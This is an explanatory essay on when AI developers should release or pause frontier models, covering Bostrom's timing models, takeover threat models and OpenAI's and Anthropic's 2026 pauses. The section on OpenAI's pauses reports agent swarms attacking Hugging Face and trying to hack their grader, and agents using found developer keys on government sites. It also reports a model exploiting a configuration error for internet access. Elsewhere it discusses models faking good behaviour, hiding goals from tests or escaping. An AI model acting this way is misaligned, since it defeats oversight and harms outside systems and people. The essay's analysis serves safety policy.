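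VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the programme had worked, because people usually publish a flaw after they have fixed it.

These counts exclude the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. Those repairs may be the programme's largest benefit. Companies can quickly fix code they own. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

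A head start therefore helps most where the people who get the model can also make the repairs. Open-source projects lacked people to check reports and write patches, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same shortage among its own reviewers. Extra months of secrecy would have helped these projects only if someone had paid for more checking and patching. They may also have less time in future, because Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. If Lambert is right that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level by the autumn, defenders had a head start of about half a year.

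### The gap between insiders and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that withholding a model from the public can increase the risk of a takeover, whether by a misaligned AI or by a small group of people using an obedient one. Its author wrote it in late June, while Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was restricted.

1. A company uses an AI internally to do AI research, and the AI builds a more capable successor.
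2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able to take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next one.
3. A takeover would happen after a release, so it seems natural to test each model thoroughly before releasing it. But the AI that did the research has already shaped the goals of the model that could take over.
4. By then it is probably too late to stop the release. The model may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre its opponents politically or escape. Competition would also push the company to sell something so useful.
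5. Safety efforts should therefore concentrate on the earlier internal use. A delay that affects only the public leaves that danger in place and lets the company's private systems get further ahead of what everyone else has seen.

The author tentatively recommends that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. If a model can do nearly all AI research, the author would prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for that research. This would reverse the order Anthropic followed with Mythos.

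A wider gap does much the same harm as OpenBrain's secrecy, and keeps outsiders from using the best systems to make better collective decisions. For a given delay, the gap grows as research speeds up. If a company moves at g times the old pace and the public gets each model d months after the staff, insiders are g × d months of old-pace progress ahead. A delay of three and a half months, as with Mythos, puts them seven months ahead if research is twice as fast, and about a year and a half ahead if it is five times as fast.

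Anthropic's precautions do look lopsided from this point of view. It reviewed Mythos for one day before wide internal use but took 15 weeks to release a model of that class publicly. It later acknowledged that it had found problems in its safety processes after staff had begun using Mythos. However, the argument is weaker for Mythos than for the systems the author fears most. Anthropic concluded that Mythos would not compress two years of AI progress into one, so the model was far from building its successors alone. But Anthropic was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any previous model, and METR's estimate for the autumn was close to that twofold pace.

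The author thinks limited release to partners misses most of the benefits of public release, because people need to use a model to learn what it can do. But the public can learn something about a model without using it. Anthropic published a detailed account of Mythos in April and was soon working with officials on the policy that became the June executive order. The six weeks of secrecy before April did more to keep governments uninformed than the nine weeks of limited release that followed.

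### Misuse and faster rivals

The most obvious objection to public release is that it helps criminals and terrorists. The author accepts that delaying the first models capable of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger for weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual releases reveal the risks and let many more defenders prepare. In the longer run, the author expects the worst weapons to come from technologies that superintelligence invents. Surviving those weapons would depend on how well society had handled takeoff in general, and the author thinks delays would make takeoff harder to handle well.

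The answer may also depend on the kind of misuse. Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help. In cybersecurity, a request that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner fix it. This is a reason to give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does.

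The author thinks Mythos-level models pose quite a low risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Anthropic was worried about a wider range of harm, including attacks that could cripple hospitals or banks without threatening civilisation. People who give more weight to such attacks have a stronger reason to favour waiting, especially since the safeguards used for Fable were not ready in February.

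A company could instead keep the gap large permanently, so that defenders had much better AI than attackers. The author accepts that this might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and need great discipline. If a much stronger model then suddenly became public, perhaps through theft or a less careful rival, society would have no practice with anything like it.

Public release also speeds up AI research elsewhere, which the author calls plausibly the biggest drawback. Rivals can distill the model or use it to automate their own research, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the developer's lead. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, and that developers could limit the damage by blocking requests that would help with frontier research.

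This drawback is larger for a company like Magma, which plans to use its lead for safety work. If Magma were six months ahead and public access to its system made its rivals one and a half times as fast, its lead would allow a pause of four months instead of six. A company that doesn't intend to pause gives up much less safety by releasing its system, so the author's case is strongest against companies that hide their models and keep racing.

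The author also concedes that delaying public release might lead to delays in internal use, for instance by getting companies and officials used to the idea that some models need to wait. The author adds that people who support delays for this reason should say so. The events of June offer little sign of such an effect, since the government negotiated with two companies over who could buy their models and didn't interfere with their research.

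### Withholding a discovery

A developer can also release a model but keep some of its results secret. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted only a small team, working with its staff, to continue. The companies had told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found.

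In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Withholding one result deprives the public of much less than withholding the whole model, because people can still use the model for everything else. Secrecy may also be more justified for a weakness in an encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw. A company can often patch its own program within weeks, but replacing an encryption method means changing every system that relies on it, which can take years. Publishing the details early would help attackers throughout that time.

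But a result is harder to contain than a model. It may fit in a short message, and anyone with a similar system might rediscover it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Keeping a result secret is useful only if engineers use the time to replace what is weak, and they need to know at least which methods to abandon. Outsiders also cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. A human-level system could produce dangerous results in many fields at once, and its developer would need to settle in advance who should hear about them and who would decide.

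## How long to wait: models of the best moment to deploy

A developer that holds back its system has to decide how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but meanwhile people die of diseases it might have cured, and wars, pandemics and other developers' AI remain dangerous. Several models estimate when further delay would do more harm than good.

### The basic trade-off

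*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a simple model from 2021 before building more elaborate ones. In the simple model, threats such as nuclear war or engineered viruses could wipe out humanity in any year. A superintelligence ends this danger if it works as intended and kills everyone if it doesn't. The developer can launch it at any time and wants only to maximise the chance of a good outcome.

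Let p be the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and m the yearly danger of waiting. If the developer waits t years, the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. The developer should wait until the risk of launching has fallen to

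m / (m + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves each year (r = 0.69), and each year of waiting reduces the value of a successful launch by 1%. The developer should launch when the risk reaches 0.01/(0.69 + 0.01), or about 1.4%, which takes 3.8 years.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
| 6 months | 14% | 85% |
| 1 year | 10% | 89% |
| 2 years | 5% | 93% |
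| 3.8 years | 1.4% | 95% |
| 10 years | 0.02% | 90% |

A developer with a lead of only six months could cut the risk to about 14% before rivals arrive, achieving a third of the possible improvement in the chance of a good outcome. Waiting then becomes more dangerous, because a rival might launch something worse. With these numbers, the leader should launch immediately if rivals raise the danger of waiting above about 11% a year. If they don't, or if they agree to wait too, it should continue its safety work.

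*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the rival explicitly. Two states face the same choice between safety and speed as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but here safety depends on how long each state spends studying safety before deploying.

The best delay also depends on how fast safety research goes. The next table again starts from a 20% risk and a 1% yearly loss from waiting.

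| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Risk after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 8.7% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 0.4% | 6.3% |

In the model, launching immediately is best if research reduces the risk of launching by less than about 4% a year, because waiting achieves too little. The model also implies that even a very dangerous system is eventually worth launching, since a constant yearly danger from other sources is certain to kill everyone in the end. But people can reduce those other dangers without superintelligence, for example with treaties and vaccines, and each reduction is a reason to wait longer.

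The yearly danger may also look different to different actors. If humanity's chance of extinction is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts the risk from launching the AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches 0.9%. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at 8.7%. Giving such a government better safety methods could backfire, because it might then launch before a more patient developer was ready. But if it was going to launch anyway, the methods would at least make its system safer.

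### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom measures the harm of waiting differently, by considering only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. The main danger to them is death from ordinary causes, which kill about 170,000 people a day. He compares developing AI to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, because refusing the operation is dangerous too. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

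He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. When a reader objected to the first figure, Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable, since the calculation leaves out many important factors.

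His next model lets the developer wait. The yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
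| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The original has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by running the model again.)

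Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, even a 95% risk is worth taking in this model, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 70 years.

Bostrom then adds three assumptions in turn. The first is that people value each future year 3% less than the year before it. The second is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third is that people are averse to risk. For example, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

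| Assumptions (risk falls by 10% a year) | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus a better life afterwards | At once | 6.7 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even in the last row, the developer launches with an 18% chance of killing everyone in the first case and a 21% chance in the second.

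These are averages, and individuals would choose differently. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months for someone with ten years to live and just over three years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

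### When a pause is worth most

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of human-level work exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and get its help. Progress later slows again because the easiest discoveries come first.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | A 20% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
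| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Very slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | Lower, but very gradually |

The best pause here lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. A company with a short lead may still get much of the benefit. If the risk starts at 20%, a six-month pause lowers it to about 13%, about 70% of the reduction that the full 1.3 years would achieve.

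The pause would have to come at the right time. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and begins to halve each year only once researchers have the finished system. A company that pauses for six months before finishing it still faces a 20% risk, while pausing for six months afterwards cuts the risk to 14%.

Bostrom advises the developer to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing before using it at full scale. In some of his scenarios, the developer should hurry. In one example, human-level AI is five years away, the risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by only 5% a year until then. Under the model's best policy, the developer would build the system immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

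But hurrying may also reduce safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers who race have less time to study AI at each level of ability and devote more of their staff and AI to getting ahead. They would therefore reach each level knowing less about safety than if they had gone slowly. In Bostrom's model, going faster shortens the time for early research but doesn't make the final system more dangerous in any other way.

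*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different dates. Researchers who wait can use stronger models, and their findings have less time to become outdated before development ends. But until they do the research, the company is less protected from the dangers of its existing systems, so a later pause is not always better, even when later research is more productive. In one example, a company pauses for its entire 12-month lead and moves its research computing power to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual.

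A finished system can also be dangerous before launch. Bostrom treats launch as a single event, although he acknowledges that it may be gradual. During the wait, the developer might use the system internally in risky ways, the system might commit sabotage, or someone might steal it. Waiting might therefore become more dangerous just when Bostrom expects research to be most productive.

He does consider other dangers that might grow as human-level AI approaches. In the scenario above, with a 20% initial risk, doubling the yearly death rate would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. A medical breakthrough would favour a longer wait, because more people would live to see the launch.

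### What tests can add

A developer can leave its launch date open. In another of Bostrom's models, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, but it can test the system each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk.

Suppose the developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 5% or an 80% risk. A system with the lower risk passes a test 95% of the time, and one with the higher risk passes 20% of the time, so a single pass raises the probability that the risk is 5% from 50% to 83%. The developer can launch early after several passes but should wait if the system fails repeatedly.

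Testing can make the launch safer or riskier. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer still benefits in the second case, because it avoids waiting years to launch systems that have done well in tests.

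The model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. A system that hid its goals might pass every test, in which case the developer would learn nothing from a pass. The developer also has to be willing to wait if the system fails, a willingness Bostrom calls crucial.

### People who don't exist yet

How long to wait depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is then eight months. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1% a year, would use the simple model and wait 29 years. The risk at launch would then be 0.9% instead of 19%. But at Bostrom's death rate, about half of the people now alive would die during the wait.

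Even a modest concern for future people removes most of the case for hurrying. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tried a compromise in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they would still expect to live about 1,000 years, but the best delay would rise from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%.

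The same reader asked whether people would kill 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% very long lives. This would give people now alive the same average lifespan as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. It is arguably less terrible than the launch, because the survivors could have children, yet almost everyone would reject it. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that such a lottery would make people's lives very unequal. The cases do differ, but the comparison shows how much his model leaves out by treating extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

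Another critic argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he gives the person-affecting view some weight, like a party in a parliament, but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. His earlier work explored what follows from valuing all future people.

Readers also disagreed about what people want. One pointed to falling birth rates and how little governments do about the distant future, and concluded that most people care mainly about those already alive. Others replied that people who care little about distant generations might still regard human extinction as a catastrophe. People can hold both attitudes, and the second is enough to justify waiting longer than Bostrom's models suggest.

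### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, the developer of a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before launching. He considers requiring everyone's consent too strict, because it would amount to a ban.

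The earlier paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a passenger's family in the car. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Any sane passenger would refuse. Bostrom could reply that his patients stand to gain centuries of life, not five minutes. But a larger benefit wouldn't give the driver permission to jump without asking.

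In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that analysing the choice is useful regardless of who should make it, just as a doctor's analysis can help a patient decide. He also expects the real decision-making process to be far from ideal. Häggström worries that people with power over AI will treat the analysis as permission. To address this worry, a company would need to obtain some form of public authorisation for its launch before a rival forced it to hurry.

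### Can anyone estimate the numbers?

The charity evaluator GiveWell tried a simple version of this calculation, using a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the overall risk of extinction, but that the answer depended heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate. A model by the economist Charles Jones, described in *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024), has similar problems, because the amount of risk worth taking depends on how much AI would increase growth, how dangerous it is, and how much people would benefit from becoming richer.

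For superintelligence, nobody knows even the starting risk. Lifland and his co-author studied the same plan but gave the imaginary company Magma different chances of avoiding a catastrophe, 25% and 56%. The rate of safety progress may be even harder to estimate, because researchers would have to know how much each discovery had reduced the risk.

An error in this rate can have perverse effects. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk at which the developer should launch is

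(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Under the model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 3.4% if research halves it each year, 19% if research cuts it by 10% a year, and 69% if research cuts it by 1% a year. A company whose safety research was going badly could therefore use the model to justify launching a more dangerous system. Its executives might also sincerely conclude that the research had stalled when it needed a different approach or more staff.

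The possible outcomes are uncertain too. Some readers objected that a superintelligence might leave people alive in permanent servitude or suffering, which could be worse than death. Others doubted that everyone would receive the extra years. If only a tenth of people did, and the rest still lived another 40 years, the average would be 176 and the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 77%. Bostrom warns readers not to focus too much on the specific numbers, and his models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

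### Starting and ending a pause

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development may move to less careful countries or to the military. If better chips and algorithms accumulate during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

He prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. A government could order a longer pause, or several could agree on one, but he thinks such a pause would be more likely to last too long. Officials might postpone the launch a little every year. Even if each official's preferences were consistent, whoever was in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more years.

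If research proceeds as expected, the model's recommended delay shrinks as the risk falls. Rerunning it therefore wouldn't produce another three-year delay each time, as one reader suspected it might. A developer could follow the same principle by committing in advance to the level of risk at which it would launch and the evidence needed to show it had reached that level. This would work only if people could measure the risk well enough to agree on when to launch.

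Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that many of these dangers come from badly designed pauses, and that governments would end a well-designed one once they agreed that the technology was safe. That may be too hopeful, because governments could disagree about safety for decades. A leading developer acting alone has the opposite problem, because its pause would probably end after a few months whether or not the system was safe.

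## Delaying the next model: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried a small version of this in 2026, holding back the training of their most advanced models for a few weeks. Neither company had human-level AI, and each decided for itself when to stop and restart.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped in July, after a group of its agents attacked the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members to help the rest, and tried to hack the program that graded its work. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

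On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents collected public data from the Department of Education using developer keys they had found. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that within hours OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet.

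The second pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming training with stronger defences.

OpenAI had also postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

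OpenAI expects to have to pause again when other problems emerge. This approach depends on problems emerging while they are still small, and a system that hid its goals until it was powerful would give the company no early warning.

### What Anthropic held back

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The model does not exist yet, although some headlines described the postponement as a delayed release. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

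The company took several other steps at about the same time.

| Step | What Anthropic stopped or limited | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, until misuse classifiers improve | Sale of existing models |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Testing, and work on monitoring and controls |
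| 14-day waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security work with the new model |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The group includes several senior leaders, and dozens of others had already moved indefinitely (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). These moves could slow the company for longer than the training delay does. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and the company now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

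Smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone at the company would expose it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also check whether the pause was real.

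Anthropic's share price rose by 7 or 8% on the morning of the announcement, only 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. One morning's trading can't show how investors would react to a year-long pause, but it is some evidence that a listed company can delay a model for six weeks without a shareholder revolt.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei says two developments changed his mind about the pace of progress. One was recursive self-improvement, his term for using AI to build better AI, which he believes had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and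 perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability and they used that time for alignment.

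This is close to Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once researchers have the right system to study. However, Amodei opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, thinks AI will bring great benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's restraint will spread. When a recruit accepts a job because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to persuade a company to fall behind its competitors.

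### Why a short delay shrinks

The AI Futures Project estimated how much the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of the research continues during the delay. Staff can keep using Anthropic's existing models to find better methods, which the next training run can then use.

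Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the commercial effect, since releasing the next product several weeks late could lose Anthropic sales and prestige. But if its research slips by only a few days, so does its progress towards automated AI research, and Anthropic gives up very little of the lead that matters most in takeoff.

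The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. The company says it delayed training mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the next model, better security would be worth much more than a three-day delay.

A waiting period works differently, because it stops a finished model from speeding up research. The company does not stand still in the meantime, though, as it can go on using the previous model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast. In 14 days the company does 28 days' worth of research at the unaided pace instead of 30.8. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 2.8 days' worth in a little over a day. In general, a wait of w days costs

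w × (1 − a/b)

days, where a is the speed of research with the old model and b is the speed with the new one.

| Speed with old model | Speed with new model | Time lost to one 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.3 days |
| 2 | 3 | 4.7 days |
| 2 | 4 | 7 days |

A single wait therefore always sets the company back by less time than the wait lasts. But the company has to wait again after each new model, and every delay also postpones later models, so the setbacks add up.

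### What repeated waits achieve

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives the median effect of maintaining a waiting period throughout takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
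|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays get longer for later milestones because the company has to wait more times before reaching them. The two sets of estimates are consistent with each other, but this is not evidence that the modelling is right, because both come from the same group. Lifland also warns that his figures are medians of wide ranges.

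Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a deliberately generous estimate of the total delay: 84 days. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of models before it could no longer stop its AI, and that all progress would halt during each 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of this, mainly because in their model research continues with a system that is only slightly behind.

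These delays are all far shorter than Amodei's "extra year or two". Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days in Gould and Bostock's 14-day case and 2.1 days in the 60-day case. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months. Amodei's proposal would allow this, since he wants a government agency to be able to extend the initial 60 to 90 days substantially.

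The real effect could also be smaller than the table's estimates. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to stay below that threshold by making a series of small upgrades and using each one immediately.

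But a waiting period also gives people time to examine a model before it helps to shape its successor, which is when *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety work matters most. Two weeks would allow much better tests than the one-day review that Anthropic gave Mythos, even if the wait hardly delayed superintelligence.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants to add the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help people learn how to align AI as it improves, and would prevent a wide gap between what insiders and the public can use.

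Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used its unreleased models for capabilities research in November, when it had paused releases because its misuse safeguards were not good enough. This would have given the company a strong reason to fix its safeguards, but also to release the models before the safeguards were ready. Rivals would also have gotten access earlier.

### A cap on computing power

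Lifland and his colleagues see more promise in a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. One version would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power. Its supporters estimate a delay of about a year, nearly three times what Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait.

A cap has a larger effect because it slows research all the time, whichever model the company uses. If a company devotes 60% of its computing power to capabilities research, a 15% cap cuts that computing power to a quarter of its former level. In Cotra's model, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power for experiments, so with the same labour, progress would be half as fast. But AI workers also need chips. If they did all the work and their chips counted towards the cap, labour would fall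 to a quarter too, and so would the pace of progress.

The company could use the other chips for safety research or to serve customers, so it would lose less revenue than if it had to switch them off. But it could spend that revenue on more chips, and 15% of a supply twice as large would allow twice as much of the capped research. The percentage would have to fall as the supply grew to hold that research to the same amount.

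Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a company could describe profitable work, such as training from human feedback, as safety research. Someone would also need to see how each company divides its chips, the check Anthropic dropped during METR's study.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power but is more enthusiastic about a rule that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match. He prefers this rule because it rewards companies for making AI safer, since a company that finds a good safety method can go ahead with its model, while a cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally.

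The AI Futures Project thinks such a rule is wrong for now. Someone would have to judge whether a developer had shown that its model was safe enough, and Lifland expects disputes over those judgements. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's hidden goals. A cap is therefore the better choice while nobody can reliably tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Amodei's rule would become more attractive if researchers developed reliable tests.

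### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei would combine his rule and the waiting period with three other requirements. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

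He suggests that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted. Like Anthropic after the Fable 5 order, he wants a clear administrative process for any decision to block a model, so that officials cannot act secretly or on a whim.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would set a minimum standard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, strongly supports both state freedom to go further and this continued liability.

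A company that voluntarily waits 90 days falls behind competitors that don't wait. A law requiring all of them to wait could prevent this by keeping their relative positions roughly the same. The companies can't simply arrange this among themselves because, as Amodei acknowledges, some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity dispute

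On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

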